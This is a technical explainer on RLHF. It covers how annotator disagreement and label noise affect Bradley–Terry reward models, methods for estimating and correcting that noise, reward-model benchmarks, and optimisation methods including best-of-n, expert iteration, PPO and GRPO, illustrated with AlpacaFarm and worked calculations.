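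The test also can't detect faults that models share with people, such as an excessive bias toward length. It also favors consistency, which made GPT-4 a poor simulator. In 49 of the 71 passing combinations, the model increased the group's agreement. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version, which a model fails if it makes the labels either too consistent or too inconsistent. This version would be better for simulators used to compare training methods.

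### What disagreement between people means

A simulator can vary as much as people do, but for different reasons. AlpacaFarm's coin flips model disagreement as error, on the assumption that each pair has a better answer and people sometimes fail to choose it. The usual remedy is to collect several labels and keep the majority. This works well when a question has a factual answer, such as how often a name appears in a document, and Kraus and Kroll agree that disagreement on such questions is noise.

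Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement among annotators becomes informative as tasks draw more on people's beliefs and experience, as in deciding what counts as sexist language. Forcing agreement on such tasks can ruin the data. They cite UCLA researchers who defined violence on television so strictly that their annotators agreed very well, but the resulting categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* at the same level of violence as an action crime series, which few viewers would accept.

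Preference labels fall somewhere between these cases. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a paper on legitimate differences between annotators, cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Over 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements looked like pure mistakes. The rest came from causes such as different views on how to weigh accuracy against brevity or tone. Xu and colleagues argue that this variety is worth preserving for its own sake, even where it doesn't improve a model. They want datasets to include every annotator's label instead of only the majority or the average.

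If disagreement among annotators is error, flipping labels at random imitates it reasonably well. But if it reflects lasting differences between people, the deviations should have a pattern, with some simulated annotators regularly preferring brief answers and others thorough ones. AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators do this to a small extent, but their judgments mostly cluster by underlying model, and there is no reason to think GPT-4 and ChatGPT differ in the way two crowdworkers do.

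There is a third possibility, which is that some labels express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences", draw on survey research going back to the 1960s. In that research, many people answered political questions almost at random when an interviewer asked them again months later. They had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of label:

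- a *non-attitude*, where the annotator has no preference to report
- a *constructed preference*, which the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out
- a *measurement artifact*, caused for example by wording that people interpret differently
- a *genuine preference*, which stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings

They propose to tell these apart by rewording items, repeating them in later sessions and changing the order of the answers. They found that inconsistency was widespread in two datasets of human feedback and tended to push ratings in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

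Removing any group of annotators reverses some close votes, so the 18.6 per cent figure is most informative when compared with the effect of removing the same number at random. The filter may also catch people who find a question difficult. Judgements of harm are among the most value-laden that annotators make. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences between two concrete answers when one is clearly better, and many of AlpacaFarm's instructions are simple requests of that sort.

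Still, the argument shows that the human variability of 0.35 could have several causes. Lasting differences between crowdworkers, careless mistakes and labels with no preference behind them would all raise it. Separating these causes requires labels from the same person on the same pair at different times, which aren't available from comparing one crowdworker with three others.

### Simulating groups and individuals

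If people differ in lasting ways, a simulator could try to reproduce particular people or groups instead of an average. A simulator that matches the average may not match every group. Omar and colleagues tested this on DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations that records annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed the replacement test when the human labels came from all annotators. When they ran the test separately for each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed for every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed for Latinx annotators.

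The most direct evidence on individuals comes from *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), in which 32 trained annotators compared chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each person made 100 comparisons per task and could choose either reply or "neutral". For each task, 40 of a person's comparisons were available as examples for the prompt, and the other 60 were used to test predictions of their choices. Each prompt included between one and eight of the person's earlier choices. Some prompts also included a log of the person's clicks and reading times, or a transcript of the person explaining each choice while watching a replay of the session.

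Without personal examples, the judging models correctly predicted 45.2 per cent of choices about harmlessness and 49.6 per cent about helpfulness, while guessing would get 33.3 per cent. With personal examples, the averages over all models and prompts rose to 48.0 and 51.0 per cent. Examples from the person whose choices were being predicted worked better than examples from other people, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so some of the gain came from information specific to that person. Spoken explanations helped most but took about five times as long per item to collect as click logs, which tended to make predictions worse.

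The best all-round set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples with explanations, reached 58.1 per cent on harmlessness and 55.8 per cent on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model without examples. But He and colleagues chose it from 64 set-ups using these same test results, so its lead would probably shrink on new comparisons.

Always predicting the label that a person uses most often, which for many people was "neutral", did about as well as PersonaJudge, with no significant difference on either task. The cases that matter most for simulating individuals are those in which someone departs from the majority, which happened on a little over a fifth of items. On these items, PersonaJudge predicted the person's choice 36.7 per cent of the time for harmlessness and 36.0 per cent for helpfulness. He and colleagues stress that always predicting the majority view would score zero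 here. Picking one of the three labels at random, however, would score 33.3 per cent.

People who often chose "neutral" or often disagreed with the majority were the hardest to predict. The ten annotators who did both tasks chose "neutral" at similar rates in each (a correlation of 0.73), so choosing it often may be a lasting trait. Being easy to predict was not a lasting trait, since prediction accuracy for an annotator on one task was only weakly related to accuracy on the other.

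All four judging models in this experiment were well behind the best of 2026, and newer ones may do better. He and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so the room for improvement is unknown. An accuracy of 58 per cent is fairly close to the consistency of a person who would repeat only 70 per cent of their own choices, but far below that of someone who would repeat 95 per cent.

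## Fitting a reward model to pairwise labels

Preference labels cover only the pairs of answers that an annotator has compared, so a reward model has to score the policy's new answers. The reliability of those scores depends on the number of labels, the errors in them and the model trained on them.

### The loss for one pair

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned their reward model from the SFT model. The last layer of a language model converts an internal vector into a probability for every next token. A reward model replaces this layer with a *scalar head*, which multiplies each entry of the vector at the end of the answer by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a single number, r(x, y). The model processes each answer separately.

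Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₀ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). Training looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, each pair contributes the loss

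L = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) = ln(1 + e^(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w))).

This loss is still a standard choice. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, also uses it to train its own reward models.

Suppose the annotator preferred the answer with explanations to the one-sentence answer for the question about causes of stress. A half-trained reward model scores the preferred answer 0.4 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is −0.6, so the model assigns the observed label a probability of σ(−0.6) = 0.354, and the loss is −ln 0.354 = 1.04.

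The derivative of the loss is −0.646 for the preferred answer's score and +0.646 for the rejected answer's. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the first score and lowers the second by the same amount. With a step size of 0.5, the scores become 0.72 and 0.68. The preferred answer now scores slightly higher, and the loss has fallen to 0.67.

The model gave a probability of 0.646 (1 − 0.354) to the outcome that didn't happen. If the preferred answer had been ahead by 3, this figure would have been 0.05, and the pair would hardly have affected training. If it had been behind by 3, the figure would have been 0.95. A wrong label on an obvious pair therefore has one of the strongest effects on training. In practice, each update changes the model's weights rather than the scores directly, so the scores of similar answers to other instructions change too.

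Adding 5 to the scores of both answers in a pair leaves the loss unchanged, and the amount added can differ between prompts. Pairwise labels therefore can't establish that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to a different prompt, or that both answers in a pair are bad. To compare reward models, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the untrained policy's answers averaged zero. Choosing the best of several answers to the same prompt doesn't require this shift.

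### What random flips do to the scores

The earlier calculation for AlpacaFarm's coin flips has a general form. If chance reverses each label with probability ε, an answer that the annotator prefers with probability p wins with probability

q = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

At AlpacaFarm's flip rate of 0.25, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.7.

With unlimited labels for a pair, the average loss is −q ln σ(Δ) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(Δ)), where Δ is the gap between the two scores. Its derivative is σ(Δ) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = q, or Δ = ln(q / (1 − q)). The table shows the result for several strengths of preference at a flip rate of 0.25.

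| True probability | Observed probability | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 4.60 | 1.07 |

The better answer keeps the higher score in every row, and would at any flip rate below one half. But the gap in scores shrinks more for strong preferences than for weak ones. The observed probability never rises above 0.75, so no fitted gap can exceed ln 3, or 1.10.

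This calculation treats each pair separately, which is reasonable for AlpacaFarm, where every instruction has only one pair. With several answers to one instruction, a shrunken gap no longer equals the sum of the smaller shrunken gaps that make it up, and even unlimited data can produce the wrong order. For example, if answers A, B, C and D have true rewards of 4, 3.6, 1.8 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D, the fitted gap between A and D is 1.05 and the other two are 0.75 each. This puts B 1.50 above D, and therefore above A. Comparing every answer with every other equally often, as in a full ranking, prevents this.

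Real datasets are also finite, and AlpacaFarm has only one label per training pair. Where the true probability is 0.9, flipping raises the share of wrong labels from one in ten to three in ten. Even with a majority vote of three labels, flipping would raise the error rate from 3 to 22 per cent. A reward model has to pool evidence from similar pairs instead, which works only if the dataset contains enough of them. A large model can also memorise individual wrong labels.

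Errors that cluster on certain prompts do more lasting damage. Suppose annotators often fall for confident but false answers on some technical topic, and 60 per cent of the labels there are reversed. If the true probability of preferring the better answer is 0.9, the labels favour it with a probability of only 0.42. The reward model then learns to rank the worse answer higher, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not correct the mistake. Smaller differences in error rate also distort the fitted rewards. The same true probability of 0.9 produces a reward gap of 1.82 where 5 per cent of labels are flipped and 0.85 where 25 per cent are.

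Experiments suggest that reward models can tolerate random errors in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which concerns graded preference labels, reports 84.3 per cent accuracy without added noise on RewardBench, an older public test where guessing scores about 50 per cent. When half of the training labels were arbitrary, as in AlpacaFarm, accuracy fell to 75.7 per cent, a loss of only about a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. Accuracy on safety questions held up well, probably because those preferences are clearer.

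Ambiguous pairs cause problems even when no labels are flipped. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a test on synthetic comparisons in which between 10 and 80 per cent of the pairs were made near-ties, with preference probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The more near-ties there were, the worse the choices based on the fitted rewards. The paper recommends considering whether to filter such pairs out. Near-ties do indicate that two answers deserve similar scores, but a single binary label records this poorly.

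### How much data, and how large a model

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and the size of the reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size had a loss close to chance. Chance is a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, which a model gets by giving both answers the same score. Above 2,000 comparisons, all the models improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. Larger models didn't need many fewer comparisons to reach this threshold, although Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be specific to their set-up.

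They also checked whether the small datasets had provided too few training steps. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the models had lacked new pairs rather than training steps.

The gold model's labels contained no random errors, so 2,000 is optimistic for human data. AlpacaFarm's label flips roughly quadruple the number of labels needed to detect a preference, which would raise the threshold to about 8,000, close to the 10,000 pairs available. This extrapolation is rough because the two projects used different models and instructions. AlpacaFarm's reward model still learned something useful, since both PPO and best-of-n sampling used it to improve on the SFT model.

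In newer results, training data appears to matter at least as much as model size. Malik and colleagues trained and released a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scored 76.1 per cent on their benchmark and an 8-billion-parameter one that scored 72.8. But Skywork-Reward-V2, another 8-billion-parameter model built from the same Llama 3.1 family, had the highest score in their comparison, 84.1 per cent. The starting model also mattered, especially for mathematics, where reward models built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat 70-billion-parameter ones built from Llama. Combining two preference datasets gave better average results than using either alone.

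Malik and colleagues also questioned the custom of training on the data only once to avoid overfitting. Eight of their eighteen best models had trained on it twice. This is in slight tension with Gao and colleagues' finding that repetition had no effect, but it doesn't contradict their main point that repetition can't replace missing data.

### Estimating noise in public datasets

AlpacaFarm's flip rate is known because its designers chose it. For existing datasets, researchers must infer the error rate from the labels, and their estimates range from about 1 to 48 per cent.

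*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a software library for finding mislabeled data. Roughly, Cleanlab compares each label with a trained classifier's predictions and flags the label if the classifier strongly favors a different one.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
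| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

For the first three datasets, Pan and colleagues used a threshold to turn ratings of single answers into "good" and "bad" labels. They don't explain how they handled HH-RLHF and SHP, whose labels mark the better of two answers. If they marked winners as good and losers as bad, the two highest figures mean little. A good answer can lose to a better one, so a classifier that reads one answer at a time can't reliably predict such labels. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half of them, and SHP's figure is close to that.

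Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked preference labels by scoring both answers in each pair with FsfairX, an independent reward model built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In four general datasets (UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, TuluDPO and ORPO), the answer labelled as preferred received the higher score in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Agreement was higher in a code dataset, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to spot than a slightly less helpful explanation.

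It would be a mistake to conclude that 20 to 30 per cent of these labels are wrong, because the reward model makes errors too. Suppose that it ranks 80 per cent of pairs correctly, that 90 per cent of the labels are correct, and that the two kinds of error are independent. They will then agree on

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

or 74 per cent of pairs, with only a tenth of the labels wrong. Many answers are also nearly identical, and Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some choices between them are arbitrary. In other cases the annotator may have had a legitimate preference that the reward model doesn't share. The check can miss errors as well. If the annotator and the reward model both overrate long answers, they will agree on the same mistakes.

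Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second reward model and got similar results. This makes it less likely that a quirk of FsfairX explains the results, but biases common to reward models still could. They also built a new dataset, UltraMix, from only the pairs where FsfairX agreed with the label. Models trained on UltraMix did better on average than models trained on TuluDPO, the best of the existing datasets, even though UltraMix is 30 per cent smaller. But they had also selected for well-written prompts and a suitable mix of tasks, and no single filter was enough. The improvement is therefore a good reason to filter preference data, but only weak evidence about how many of the discarded labels were wrong.

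### Correcting for noise

When the flip rate is known and the same for every pair, there is an exact correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it for DPO, but the algebra also works for the reward-model loss. It replaces the loss for each pair with

((1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) − ε L(y_l, y_w)) / (1 − 2ε),

where L(y_l, y_w) is the loss if the label were reversed. At a flip rate of 0.25, this is 1.5 times the ordinary loss minus 0.5 times the reversed one. Averaged over all possible flips, it equals the loss on clean labels. The larger weights make training less stable, however, and a model that memorises its labels can push the corrected loss down without limit by widening the gaps.

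AlpacaFarm is a favourable test for this correction because its simulator flips labels at a known rate of exactly 25 per cent, which is the same for every pair. With human labels, the rate is unknown and varies between pairs. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses that don't require knowing this rate. A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the reversed label always add up to the same constant. Uniform flips then rescale the average loss and add a constant to it, so the same reward model still minimises it. The Bradley–Terry loss isn't symmetric, because the sum of its two values grows as the gap between the two rewards widens. However, a symmetric loss loses information about how strong each preference is.

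Pan and colleagues designed SelectiveRM to handle errors that vary from prompt to prompt. During training, the method selects which labels to ignore.

1. A pretrained model converts each prompt and answer into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together.
2. The reward model predicts a score for every item in the batch.
3. An algorithm matches labels with predictions. A match is cheap if the two items are similar and the label fits the prediction.
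4. The algorithm matches only a fixed share of the labels, roughly the share believed to be correct, and leaves out the most expensive ones.
5. The reward model trains on the matched labels.

SelectiveRM treats a label as suspicious if it contradicts what the model predicts for similar answers. Pan and colleagues tested this by reversing 20 per cent of the training labels in three datasets and leaving the test labels unchanged. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean squared error was 0.089 with ordinary training and 0.057 with SelectiveRM, a reduction of 36 per cent. The reduction was 24 per cent on HelpSteer and 11 per cent on UltraFeedback. Older methods had already achieved much of this reduction. The best of them reached 0.062, 0.066 and 0.108 on the three datasets, compared with SelectiveRM's 0.057, 0.063 and 0.107.

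The better reward models also improved the policies trained on them. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B against each reward model, and a language model judged its replies to the HarmBench safety test. It rated 74.5 per cent of them safe when the reward model was trained with SelectiveRM and 72.7 per cent when it was trained the ordinary way.

These results come from labels on single answers rather than pairs, so the gain may be different for a Bradley–Terry reward model. Pan and colleagues also tested an easier problem than the one that motivated their work. They argue that real errors depend on the prompt, but the flip rates they report depend at most on whether the original label was good or bad. They acknowledge that the method could fail when errors form a consistent pattern. This is a serious limitation for simulated annotators, because if GPT-4 overrates every long answer of a certain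 kind, the wrong labels agree with one another and the filter has no basis for removing them. It might instead remove the labels of a minority of people with different tastes.

### Testing a reward model

The simplest test of a reward model is to set aside some labeled pairs and count how often the model scores the preferred answer higher. This held-out accuracy shows whether the model has learned the annotator's preferences or only memorised the training labels. Held-out labels also contain errors, which limit the accuracy a model can be expected to reach. Judging by its variability, AlpacaFarm's noisy pool picks its favored answer only about 65 per cent of the time, so a reward model that had learned the pool's preferences perfectly would score about 65 per cent on held-out noisy labels.

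Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps, and it is computed on held-out answers from the SFT model, not from the policy after further training. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but they describe their evidence as weak.

Benchmarks use answers whose quality someone has checked, which removes most of the label noise. But a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. *RM-Bench* (2024), however, found that in code and mathematics, reward models with higher scores on its own test were better at picking the best of several answers.

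Models score about 20 percentage points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. On most prompts the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Five categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. On these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give right answers, such as "red" and "green", similar scores.

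Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in best-of-n sampling. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87.

For PPO, the scores were much less informative. Malik and colleagues trained the same SFT model with 17 different reward models. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 per cent on the benchmark led to policies of about the same quality. Some with even higher scores did considerably worse, because they had been built from a different model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading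 the finished reward model. In AlpacaFarm, the reward model already starts from the same SFT model as the policy and learns from that model's own answers.

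## Optimising the model against a learned reward

One way to use a reward model is to sample many answers from the unchanged SFT model and keep the one that scores highest. The other methods here change the SFT model's weights so that a single sample is likely to score well.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the SFT model independently writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, but each request requires generating n answers instead of one. Dubois and colleagues used n = 1,024 by default, or more than 820,000 answers for their 805 test instructions, although they found n of about 16 worked best. They sampled at temperature 1.0, instead of the 0.7 they used for other models, to give the reward model more varied answers to choose from.

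The weights stay the same, but the procedure as a whole acts like a new policy that favours high-scoring answers. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the SFT model is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive this formula, let u be the share of the SFT model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating shows that the best draw is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to fall at u as a single draw is. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, when u comes from the best draw. In that case ln u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

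For n = 16, the result is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,024, it is 6.931 − 0.999, or about 5.93 nats. Sampling 64 times as many answers therefore moves the policy only about 4.1 nats further. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model's quality, so ranking the answers alphabetically would give the same figures.

Many papers treat the formula as exact, including the one by Gao and colleagues, who used it for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. At most, best-of-n always returns the better output, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

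The derivation above fails here because the same output can appear more than once among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. At n = 16, the formula is within 0.01 nats if δ is no more than about one in 48,000. At n = 1,024, δ must be less than one in 200 million to guarantee the same accuracy. A paragraph sampled at temperature 1.0 will usually be that improbable, but "Paris" as the answer to a question about the capital of France won't be.

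A similar limit applies to how often best-of-n can beat the SFT model when the same reward model is the judge. Suppose the SFT model writes one more answer. All n + 1 answers are equally likely to be the best, so the extra one wins with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94 per cent for n = 16. People will prefer the chosen answer less often than this if they disagree with the reward model.

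### Expert iteration and Quark

Expert iteration pays for the sampling once, during training, by teaching the model to imitate the best-of-n winners.

1. The SFT model writes n answers to each of a set of unlabelled instructions.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program stores the best answer to each instruction.
3. The SFT model trains on the stored answers, with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning.

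The resulting model needs only one sample per request. Other researchers have repeated the cycle, with each new model writing the next set of answers, but Dubois and colleagues report a single round. They got the best results with n = 16, which meant sampling 320,000 answers for the 20,000 unlabelled instructions. Sampling took about four hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, and fine-tuning took less than an hour.

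The expert-iteration model did worse than best-of-n, with both simulated and human feedback. The lengths of its answers suggest that it had learned only part of the behaviour it was imitating. With human labels, answers averaged 278 characters for the SFT model, 565 for best-of-16 and 458 for the expert-iteration model, which closed a little over 60 per cent of the gap. Length is a crude measure, but a shortfall makes sense because imitation training ignores the 15 rejected answers.

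Quark also trains on high-scoring samples, but it repeats the process many times. At each step, it samples a batch of answers from the policy, sorts them into groups by reward and marks each group with a control token. Dubois and colleagues trained only on the top group and penalised KL divergence from the SFT model with a coefficient of 0.05. The original method also includes a term that rewards varied output, but even a small weight on this term made the text much less fluent. Rewards rose during training, yet the final model was no better than the SFT model.

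### Proximal policy optimisation

PPO can lower the probability of poor answers as well as raise that of good ones. It needs a reward model, a set of unlabelled instructions and the SFT model, which serves as both the starting policy and a fixed reference. The aim is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)),

where r is the learned reward, y is an answer sampled from the current policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over answers, the second term is β times the KL divergence. (The best possible policy for this objective has a closed form, which makes direct preference training possible.)

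Suppose the policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 5 per cent more likely than the SFT model does. The log-ratio is 200 × ln 1.05, or about 9.8 nats. With β = 0.02, the penalty is about 0.2, so the answer is worth producing only if its reward is higher by more than that. Without the penalty, the policy could move freely towards unusual text that the reward model scores highly for no good reason.

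Each PPO step has five parts.

1. *Sampling.* The policy writes answers to a batch of instructions.
2. *Scoring.* The reward model gives each complete answer a score, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. *Prediction.* A second network, the value model, reads each answer up to a given token and predicts how much reward is still to come.
4. *Advantage estimation.* The program calculates how much better or worse each answer turned out than the value model predicted.
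5. *Clipped update.* The policy raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within limits. The value model trains on the rewards that the answers actually received.

The next batch comes from the updated policy.

The value model keeps differences between prompts from obscuring differences between answers. Pairwise labels don't determine how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to those for another. If the program used raw scores, even a poor answer would look like a success when all the scores for its prompt happened to be high. These errors average out over enough samples, but they make each update noisy. Subtracting the value model's prediction for the prompt removes most of this noise.

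For the question about causes of stress, the value model predicts a remaining reward of 0.5 after the opening words of an answer. The finished answer scores 0.9, and the penalties on the remaining tokens add up to 0.1. The advantage at that point is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the next token becomes more likely.

Generalised advantage estimation, the usual method for computing advantages, has two parameters, γ and λ. A γ below 1 gives less weight to later rewards, and a λ below 1 makes the estimate depend more on the value model's predictions for later tokens. AlpacaFarm sets both to 1, which gives the simple subtraction above, the actual outcome minus a single prediction. This avoids errors from the later predictions but makes the estimate noisier.

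Clipping limits how much the policy can learn from one batch. Let ρ be a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. With advantage A, the update maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any value of ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. A common choice for ε is 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, the incentive to raise it ends at 0.12. With a negative advantage, the incentive to lower it ends at 0.08. If an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the policy can still correct the mistake. Without clipping, a few lucky answers could change the policy so much that the rest of the batch would no longer resemble what it writes.

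Clipping doesn't keep the policy close to the SFT model, because the limits are reset around the current policy with each new batch. Ten steps that each multiply a probability by 1.2 raise it about sixfold. Only the KL penalty measures distance from the SFT model. Clipping still slows the drift by limiting each update, and Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty.

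PPO also moves the policy much further than best-of-n does. Best-of-n chooses among answers that the SFT model already gives, and its KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step changes the policy from the previous step, and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A divergence of six nats therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

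### AlpacaFarm's settings and costs

Dubois and colleagues sampled 512 answers at each PPO step and trained on them twice in batches of 256, for a total of four weight updates per step. The learning rate fell from a peak of 10⁻⁵ to zero over 390 steps, or ten passes through the 20,000 unlabelled instructions.

They changed two details of the code they built on. The original code rescaled the advantages within each small batch, which made training unstable when those batches were very small, so they rescaled across all 512 answers instead. They also started the value model from the reward model, which led to much higher rewards than starting it from the SFT model. This is plausible because the value model has to predict the reward model's scores, which a copy of the SFT model would have to learn from scratch.

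With both human and simulated labels, the best checkpoints came after only 40 to 80 steps, or about one to two passes through the instructions. Reaching them took less than two hours on the eight A100s. Repeating the experiment with an 80-step schedule won't give quite the same result, because the learning rate will fall to zero much sooner.

The table compares the costs, leaving out the reward model, which all three methods need.

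| Method | Answers sampled in training | Time on eight A100s | Answers per request in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0 | None | 16 |
| Expert iteration, n = 16 | 320,000 | About 4 hours of sampling, under 1 hour of fine-tuning | 1 |
| PPO, 80 steps | 40,960 | Under 2 hours | 1 |

PPO is the most complicated of the three methods, but it needed about an eighth as many training samples as expert iteration. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per request, so after about 2,700 requests its extra answers outnumber the samples PPO used in training. Best-of-n therefore takes the least computation when a small experiment is testing whether a reward model is useful, but it quickly takes the most when a model has many users.

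### A penalty that had to change with the labels

Dubois and colleagues tuned β separately for simulated and human labels, choosing 0.002 for simulated labels and 0.02 for human labels. They attribute the difference to the scale of the reward model's scores and note that the best value also depends on when training stops.

Multiplying every reward and β by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best under the objective, so the effect of β depends on its size relative to the spread of the rewards. AlpacaFarm's label flips shrink that spread, so β should be smaller too, and the paper does use a smaller β with simulated preferences than with human ones.

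But noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The probabilities of 0.73 and 0.65 estimated earlier for human and noisy simulated labels correspond to Bradley–Terry reward gaps of 0.99 and 0.62, a ratio of 1.6, which leaves a factor of about six unexplained. Some of that may come from differences in how the two reward models fitted their data. A wide range of values may also work about equally well, in which case the two chosen values exaggerate the difference.

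A researcher who tunes β on simulated labels therefore shouldn't expect the same value to work on human labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. If this also holds for human labels, a poor choice of β mostly changes which checkpoint is best. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to other settings. Finding the best checkpoint also still requires human judgements. Testing three values of β at three checkpoints each would cost almost $2,200 at AlpacaFarm's price of $242 per evaluation.

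A researcher could reduce this work by rescaling both reward models' scores to the same spread before training, or by using an adaptive coefficient, which rises or falls during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Dubois and colleagues used a fixed coefficient. A target in nats has the same meaning whatever the reward scale, but the best target still depends on how accurate the reward model is, so the value found in simulation is only a starting point.

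### Group-relative policy optimisation

The value model is expensive. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that it is typically as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, since usually only the last token receives a reward, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without it. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the value model's prediction. Each answer's advantage is

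Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2. Their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation is 0.38, so their advantages are −1.31, −0.53, 0.53 and 1.31. In the usual version, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The clipped update is the same as in PPO. The KL penalty remains, but as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, it is normally part of the loss instead of the reward.

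One advantage of GRPO for preference-based rewards is that subtracting the group's mean exactly removes any arbitrary amount added to all scores for a prompt, whereas a value model has to learn to predict that amount. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, which should make it easier to use the same β for simulated and human labels. AlpacaFarm's experiments predate GRPO and don't test this.

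The drawback is that each instruction needs more answers. A batch of 512 answers covers 512 instructions with one answer each, but only 64 with eight answers each.

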